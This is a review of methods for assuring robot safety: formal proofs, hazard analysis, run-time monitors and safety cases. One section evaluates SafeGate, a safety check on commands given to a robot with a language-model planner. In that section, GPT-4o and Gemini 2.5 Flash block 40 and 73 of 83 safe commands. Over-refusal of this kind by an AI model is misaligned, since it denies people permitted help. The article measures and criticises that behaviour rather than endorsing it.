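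### Checking a command before the robot acts

None of these rules specifies how to catch a dangerous instruction. SafeGate is an experimental system that checks commands to a robot that uses a language model as its planner. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes its six stages. The right-hand column illustrates them with a command from the paper, "bring the hot coffee to my daughter".

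| Stage | What happens | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard analysis | A language model looks for hazards in the command, the surroundings and what it knows about the user | Coffee can scald, and the daughter's age is unknown |
| 2. Matching | The system matches each hazard to a template that people have written | It finds a template for hot liquids |
| 3. Decision | Fixed rules authorise the task, refuse it or ask for more information | It asks the daughter's age and learns that she is 15 |
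| 4. Safety contract | The system combines the conditions from the templates | The lid must stay on while the robot carries the cup |
| 5. Plan check | A solver called Z3 helps check the plan against the contract | It rejects a plan that moves the cup before closing the lid |
| 6. Monitoring | The robot checks the contract before and after each action | It halts if the lid comes off |

The first stage is an automated hazard analysis. The model checks for physical harm, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous consequences, such as a box left where someone could trip. It checks for each of these four in the task alone, then in relation to the surroundings and the user, which gives 12 combinations.

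Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on a synthetic set of 230 commands and compared SafeGate with four alternatives. SELP and RoboGuard check commands or plans against constraints, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are general language models that judged each command from a single prompt. "Blocked" includes commands for which a system asked a question first.

| System | Unsafe commands authorised, out of 100 | Safe commands blocked, out of 83 |
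|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 73 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |

The system's main advantage over a plain language model is that it blocks fewer safe commands. GPT-4o also caught every unsafe command, but it blocked almost half of the safe ones, and people might soon switch off a check that does that. The comparison with SELP is less fair because SELP assumes its instructions are safe, as Obi and colleagues say.

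SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response is to ask for more information. An example is "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom", when nobody has said what is in the bottle. SafeGate asked in 28% of these cases and GPT-4o in 91%. The table above excludes these commands, although they may be common in a home.

The team also ran 30 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, to test physical safety more directly. Some hazards came from combining harmless things, some from missing information, and others from the state the robot left the room in. SafeGate blocked all 30 scenarios, while RoboGuard authorised 28. SELP authorised all ten scenarios with missing information. But every scenario was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would also have had a perfect score. The later stages ran on a physical robot, but Obi and colleagues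 report only qualitative results.

SafeGate still depends on the language model, despite its fixed rules. If the model lists no hazard and no critical unknown, the rules authorise the task by default. A proof about the rules would cover the response to a reported hazard, but not whether the report is complete. The proof about the nuclear robot's beliefs has the same limit. The researchers also wrote the first templates themselves, so the library may suit their own test commands better than tasks in other people's kitchens.

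The final stage halts the robot and blocks further actions. This may be a poor response for a humanoid that is halfway down a staircase or holding a pan over a child.

### Whether a conventional safety layer is enough

Some designers argue that nobody needs to verify the learned model if a conventional safety layer surrounds it. The layer limits speed, force and distance, and it can override the model, much like run-time assurance on a drone. Engineers can assign the layer an integrity level, and its limits apply to every task. It works well when a robot swings its arm at a worker, whatever the cause.

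But the layer works only if the model cannot interfere with it. Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. Amit Goel of Nvidia told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often and in more detail. This could prevent many needless stops, but each new link is another way for an error in the model to affect the safety system. If the safety system also relies on a learned network to recognise people, engineers face the problems of level A1 again.

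The opposing argument is that many hazards depend on the meaning of an action. Suppose a robot hands a hot pan to a four-year-old. It moves slowly, presses gently, keeps its balance and stops when the child touches it. The child is burned even though the robot stays within every limit, because the layer measures nothing that distinguishes this from handing a cold pan to an adult.

Engineers can guard against some of these hazards with a sensor and a fixed limit. A temperature sensor in the hand, for example, could stop the robot from passing anyone an object above a set temperature, even if the robot understands nothing about children. But somebody has to think of each hazard first, and many are hard to detect with a sensor. Bleach in a juice bottle weighs about the same as juice, and a box left on the stairs may not hurt anyone until after the robot has gone.

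In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that supplies training data, says that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something earlier in its decision-making has already gone wrong. He wants makers to show that their robots learn from every failure. iMerit has a commercial interest in this requirement, and constant learning also makes earlier test results less relevant. Still, Cass is right that a polished demonstration reveals little about rare events in a cluttered home.

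The evidence for checking a command's meaning is far weaker than the evidence for limiting a robot's motion. Even with no misses in 100 unsafe commands, SafeGate's true miss rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If a household gave one unsafe command a week, one or two would get through each year at that rate. At its least strict, PL d allows one dangerous failure in about 250 years of factory use. To show with the same confidence that it meets that limit at one unsafe command a week, SafeGate would have to catch about 39,000 in a row. A computer could run that many tests, but the result would apply to a home only if the test commands resembled what people there ask for.

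In a fenced factory area, the conventional approach is almost sufficient. The robot handles a short list of objects, no children are present, and a strong enough fence protects people even if the robot falls. Without the fence, balance becomes a safety function, and limits on speed and distance are no longer enough. In a home, the robot needs those limits, a safe way to fall and some check on what it is about to do. For now, a manufacturer can strengthen the safety case by restricting which objects the robot may pick up, but this limits the versatility that is much of the product's appeal.

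## What the methods cost, find and miss across the cases

Each of the eight cases relied mainly on one or two methods and left something unresolved. The table lists what those methods established and the assumptions each result depends on.

| Case | Main method | What it established | What it assumed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Standards, plus model checking of a safety controller | The controller handles three listed hazards | One operator | A second operator beside the welder |
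| Dressing robot | Guide words and STPA | 146 hazards, which became 117 formal requirements | The user follows the planned sequence | Pets, relatives and harm that builds up slowly |
| Surgical robot | Theorem proving | The tool never crosses a flat boundary | Exact tool position and a limited delay | Broken instruments and errors inside the boundary |
| Nuclear inspection robot | Model checking and theorem proving on a small safety system | The agent responds when it believes an obstacle is too close | The scanner detects the obstacle | Whether the robot stops in time |
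| Small drone | SORA's risk tables | How much evidence the flight needs | Past failures of piloted drones are a good guide | Whether the software recognises its surroundings |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Theorem proving and network solvers | Which advice is safe in the modelled encounters | Exact positions and speeds | Aircraft that manoeuvre unexpectedly |
| Driverless car | Crash rates over millions of miles | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers | A fair human benchmark | Deaths, freeways and each new release |
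| Humanoid | Limits on motion, plus an experimental command check | The check authorised none of 100 unsafe commands | A language model notices the hazard | Commands unlike those in the test |

The surgical, nuclear and aircraft proofs all assume correct sensing. Crash rates don't depend on that assumption, because they include crashes of any cause, such as a car failing to detect a pedestrian. But they can be measured only after the public has been exposed to the car.

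### What a proof costs

The best-known figures for the effort of a full software proof come from seL4, an operating-system kernel rather than a robot. It has about 8,700 lines of C code. Its developers reported in 2009 that they had spent about 20 person-years proving that the code meets its specification, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and methods. Counting only the 11 person-years, they verified fewer than four lines per person per working day.

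Teams working on robots have proved properties of much smaller pieces of software, and they tend to report computer time instead of labour. The surgical robot proof took 70 minutes and the check of the ACAS X table took eight days, but neither figure includes the time people spent building the models.

Two projects did report how long people spent on requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues took ten weeks to formalise the dressing robot's 146 requirements. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) estimates 5 to 10 minutes per requirement on four systems, including a mail-delivery robot and an underwater vehicle. At that rate, 146 requirements would take 12 to 24 hours.

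Much of the difference probably comes from what each team started with. Yan and colleagues had short requirements about software models whose signals already had names. For example, one required a painting robot's controller to set the voltage to zero when its power supply goes off. The dressing team, however, had to decide what "timely" meant.

Yan and colleagues automate most of the later steps. An engineer enters each requirement in a template, and a program turns it into a formal property. A model checker or theorem prover tests the property, and another program adds the result to the safety case. Apart from the test, the automated steps took less than 0.7 seconds on the slowest example. They estimate that an engineer working by hand would need 3 to 10 minutes to write each property and another 1 or 2 to update the safety case.

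The team calls the total saving substantial for a system with tens of requirements. Its estimates suggest that the saving may be small at first, because filling in a template takes about as long as the work it replaces. The approach is more useful when the robot's software changes, since the programs can repeat the checks and update the evidence. Templates also help engineers who cannot write formal properties. So far, the team has tried the approach only on small models with a few properties each.

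None of the projects in the table reported certification costs, and many were uncertified research prototypes. The closest available figures are the flight hours and road miles needed to test drones and cars.

### Whether AI has reduced the cost

Language models could in principle write the formal properties. Yan and colleagues say that recent attempts to use them to translate English requirements into temporal logic have had limited accuracy, and their own system uses fixed templates. None of the robot projects in the table measured how many hours an AI tool saved. Building the network solver Vibecheck with an AI coding assistant took two months, but there is no comparable figure for the work without AI, so it is unclear whether the assistant saved time.

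AI is likely to help more with proofs than with specifications. A theorem prover can reject a faulty proof written by a language model, but if the model writes the wrong property, the prover may prove it and the mistake can go unnoticed. An engineer still has to compare each property with the original requirement, as the dressing team did.

Some proofs already took little human effort without language models. For the underwater vehicle, the theorem prover Isabelle automatically found the key line of a proof that the vehicle's safety monitor can never get stuck. This property is much simpler than what the seL4 proof covers, which is one reason why effort per proof is a poor measure.

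### Comparing ways to search for hazards

Few experiments compare the methods engineers use to search for hazards. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested STPA against two older methods. In fault tree analysis, analysts start with an accident and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they start with the components, list how each could fail and trace the effects.

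The participants were 21 students in three teams of seven. Each team used all three methods to find software safety requirements, applying each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or the aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS.

| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
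| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 |

Each team had seven people, so an analysis took roughly 10 to 14 person-hours, not counting training. STPA's share was 36% larger than FMEA's, but the teams spent 23% longer on it, so its advantage per minute was about 10%. Sessions were limited to two hours, so some teams may have run out of time with STPA.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated each method's share by dividing the number of requirements it produced by the total from all three methods, so the shares cannot show requirements that all three missed. The shares also add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement was counted again each time another method produced it. If so, a method could score well by producing many requirements that the others also found. The comparison depends on only nine team reports, from students with little experience of safety analysis.

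When researchers applied FMEA and STPA separately to a car's collision avoidance system, they found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. Thirteen hazards were on both lists, for a total of 30 different hazards. FMEA alone would have missed nine of the 30, and STPA alone would have missed eight.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both searches missed. If the searches were independent, there would be about 21 × 22 / 13, or 36, hazards in total, about six of which neither found. The true number is probably higher, because people who work from the same description tend to overlook the same things.

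Other comparisons also favour STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates it above functional hazard analysis for systems in which several software-intensive parts interact. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a case study of aircraft wheel brakes in which STPA found hazards that the standard aviation process had missed, especially in software, human factors and operations. Leveson, who developed STPA, led that study, so an independent repeat would be more convincing. The evidence supports using STPA for robots with complicated software and human operators, but it more strongly supports using two methods.

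### What researchers prove about robots

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research published between 2007 and 2024. It narrowed 20,764 search results to 181 papers and counted the methods in each. A paper can appear in more than one row.

| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Run-time verification (monitors built from formal properties) | 24 |
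| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Automatic generation of plans that meet a specification | 17 |
| Automatic generation of controllers that meet a specification | 15 |
| Formal specification without formal verification | 6 |

Azaiez and colleagues found that 31 papers, or 17%, combined different formal methods. The share was 13% in an earlier survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, which covered research up to 2018. The increase may not be real, because Azaiez and colleagues used broader search terms and different databases. They also searched for model checking, run-time verification and theorem proving by name, which could have inflated the counts for those three methods. They did not search Springer's database directly, although Springer publishes the proceedings of many formal methods conferences.

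Another 31 papers applied formal methods to a robot with at least one learned component. The yearly number has risen since 2018, but was still only six in 2024. Researchers used much the same mix of methods as for other robots, except that they generated controllers automatically more often.

These counts cover published research, not industry practice. Azaiez and colleagues name three obstacles to wider use: robots combine software with continuous motion, which makes models too large to check; open surroundings are hard to model; and regulators may expect evidence other than a proof. Yan and colleagues add that engineers usually need a specialist to write the formal properties. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *System-level verification*, a short guide from York, says that most evidence about a whole robot will probably come from testing and that engineers need guidance on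 formal techniques.

### The farm robot, from hazard table to monitor

*A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025) applies several methods, each building on the last, to one robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure people's eyes. According to the paper, only 8% of the relevant research combines model checking before use with monitoring during use, as this study does.

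They began with a HAZOP, the guide-word method adapted for the dressing robot. In their risk assessment, they singled out the situation where the robot moves between rows with the light on and fails to detect a person entering the danger zone. They then built a probabilistic model of the robot, the people and the camera system, and used a model checker to calculate how likely the light was to reach someone. They concluded that the camera system had to classify correctly at least 70% of the time to reach the required safety integrity level.

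They next designed a safety controller to respond to each detection. The response depends on how close the person is and whether the person is trained:

| Zone | Trained person | Untrained person |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Sound an alert | Sound an alert and slow down |
| Yellow | Sound an alert and slow down | Switch off the light and stop |
| Red | Switch off the light and stop | Switch off the light and stop |

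A model checker took seconds to confirm that the controller always completes the right response within two time units of a detection. The camera system's learned classifier reached 94% accuracy indoors. The team also generated run-time monitors from requirements written in FRET and tried the robot in a polytunnel with simulated treatment.

Each step gave the next one something precise to check, but some weaknesses carried over. For example, if the classifier labels an untrained person in the yellow zone as trained, the controller correctly follows the rule for a trained person. The robot slows down but keeps the light on, so the person remains exposed even though the proof still holds.

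Even a SIL 1 function may fail at most once in every ten times it is needed, so the 70% threshold is enough only because the risk model includes other factors, such as how often people enter the danger zone. A farm with more visitors might need a better detector. The 94% came from indoor tests, so the detector may do worse on a wet evening among tall plants.

The five requirements cover how the robot responds when it detects someone, but not when the light may come back on. In the factory cell, Gleirscher and colleagues dealt with both how the controller responds to a person and how it lets work resume. Adam and colleagues plan to use monitor data and near misses to correct their models, which could reveal such gaps. They have not yet reported counts of alarms or near misses.

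### Monitors that revealed a hardware problem

The farm team planned for verification from the start. For *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (2022), Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues had to work with software that was already almost complete, according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025). The software guides the space-debris arm, which uses a camera to find a suitable place to grip a spent rocket stage and must make contact there with the right force, without a collision.

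The team wrote the requirements in FRETISH and used them for both the proofs and the run-time monitors. In the nuclear case, some requirements seemed to hold in simulation but not on the physical arm.

Engineers can run the same monitor on a simulated robot and a real one. If a requirement holds in simulation and fails on the hardware, they know which part of the model to examine. For example, a simulated gripper might apply exactly the force the software requests, while a real one applies more. A proof about the grasping algorithm would not reveal this difference, because the algorithm may be requesting the correct force.

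Monitoring also suited the team's late start because they could add monitors without redesigning the arm's software. By then, though, any fault in the basic design would have been expensive to fix.

### From a proof to a safety case

A proof supports a safety case only if it proves what the safety case claims. In the painting robot studied by Yan and colleagues, the controller must set the voltage to zero when the power supply goes off. The formal version only forbids the controller from doing anything else after the power-off signal until it sends the zero setting. A controller that froze after the signal would therefore pass without ever sending the setting.

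Engineers could close this gap with a deadline, as in the farm robot's requirements, or with a separate check that the controller cannot get stuck. Yan and colleagues' templates cover both kinds of property, but an engineer has to notice that the safety case needs one. The gap is easier to overlook when a program files each result automatically.

York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages, from defining the robot's operating context to verification. Each stage comes with a pattern for part of the safety case. The top-level argument has two branches, that the robot is safe within its defined operating context and that it stays safe if it leaves that context.

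For formal verification, the guidance asks for four things:

- the proof succeeded;
- the formal properties capture the intent of the safety requirements;
- the model represents the robot and its surroundings well enough;
- the team carried out the work in a trustworthy way.

The painting robot's proof would meet the first condition but might fail the second. The nuclear robot's proof is weak on the third, because the model didn't include whether the wheels had stopped. Hawkins and colleagues advise caution with formal methods for autonomous systems and recommend combining them with testing. Teams have to justify how well their tests cover the operating context, including rare and dangerous situations.

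SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and leaves learned components to separate guidance. It covers only the work before the robot goes into service, so it would not cover the farm robot's feedback from near misses.

### Scoring a robot to choose a method

In their workshop report, Farrell and colleagues propose a way to match robots to verification methods. A group of participants scored the report's case studies from 0 to 5 on ten criteria. Three criteria cover how open the surroundings are, how much they change, and how uncertain the engineers are about them. Three cover the complexity of the software, hardware and perception system. Two cover how much control people have and how quickly they would need to take over. The last two are risk and regulation.

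The group drew each set of scores as a radar plot, which has one axis per criterion. They suggest drawing similar plots to show how well each verification method handles each criterion, so that an engineer could compare the shapes and choose a method that fits. For a high-risk system, for instance, they suggest run-time verification to block dangerous manoeuvres.

The group calls its scores subjective and warns that they are separate ratings, not points on a numerical scale. The method profiles are still a proposal, so nobody has tested whether the matching works. The shape of a radar plot also depends on the order of its axes, which is unrelated to the robot.

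A bigger problem is that a method can fit well overall but fail to meet one decisive requirement. The group suggests bounded model checking, which explores a model up to a fixed number of steps, for complex perception. But a model checker needs a formal property to check, and engineers lack one for camera images. An engineer can therefore conclude from a high perception score that the problem is hard, but not that any particular method can solve it.

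### Whether autonomy and harm predict the method

All the workshop's case studies scored 4 or 5 for risk, so risk could not have separated them. The scores for regulation and take-over time varied much more. The narrow range of risk scores partly reflects the choice of case studies, since a robot vacuum cleaner would presumably score lower. Still, among robots that can seriously hurt someone, engineers need something other than risk to choose a method.

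Conventional limits on the humanoid's motion are almost enough behind a strong fence but not in a home, even though its autonomy and ability to injure are the same in both places.

Aircraft and cars show the same pattern. A mid-air collision can kill more people than a car crash, and both systems can act without a person. But the strongest evidence for collision-avoidance advice for aircraft is formal proof, while for cars it is miles driven.

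Potential harm matters more for how much evidence is needed. Under SORA, a flight over a town requires more evidence than one over farmland, and IEC 61508 recommends formal methods more strongly at higher integrity levels. York's guidance advises caution about formal methods for complex robots in complex surroundings. The two are compatible because IEC 61508 grades a specific safety function, while York's guidance covers a whole robot in its environment. Autonomy also matters because it determines whether a person is available to catch problems the evidence didn't reveal.

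Openness is therefore a better guide to the kind of evidence than autonomy or harm. But before choosing a method, engineers also need to ask whether they can describe the dangerous situations in terms of what the robot reliably measures. This can be hard even in a tightly controlled operating theatre, because every patient's anatomy is different. It can be easier in airspace, which is less controlled, because distance, height and speed describe most of what matters about another aircraft.
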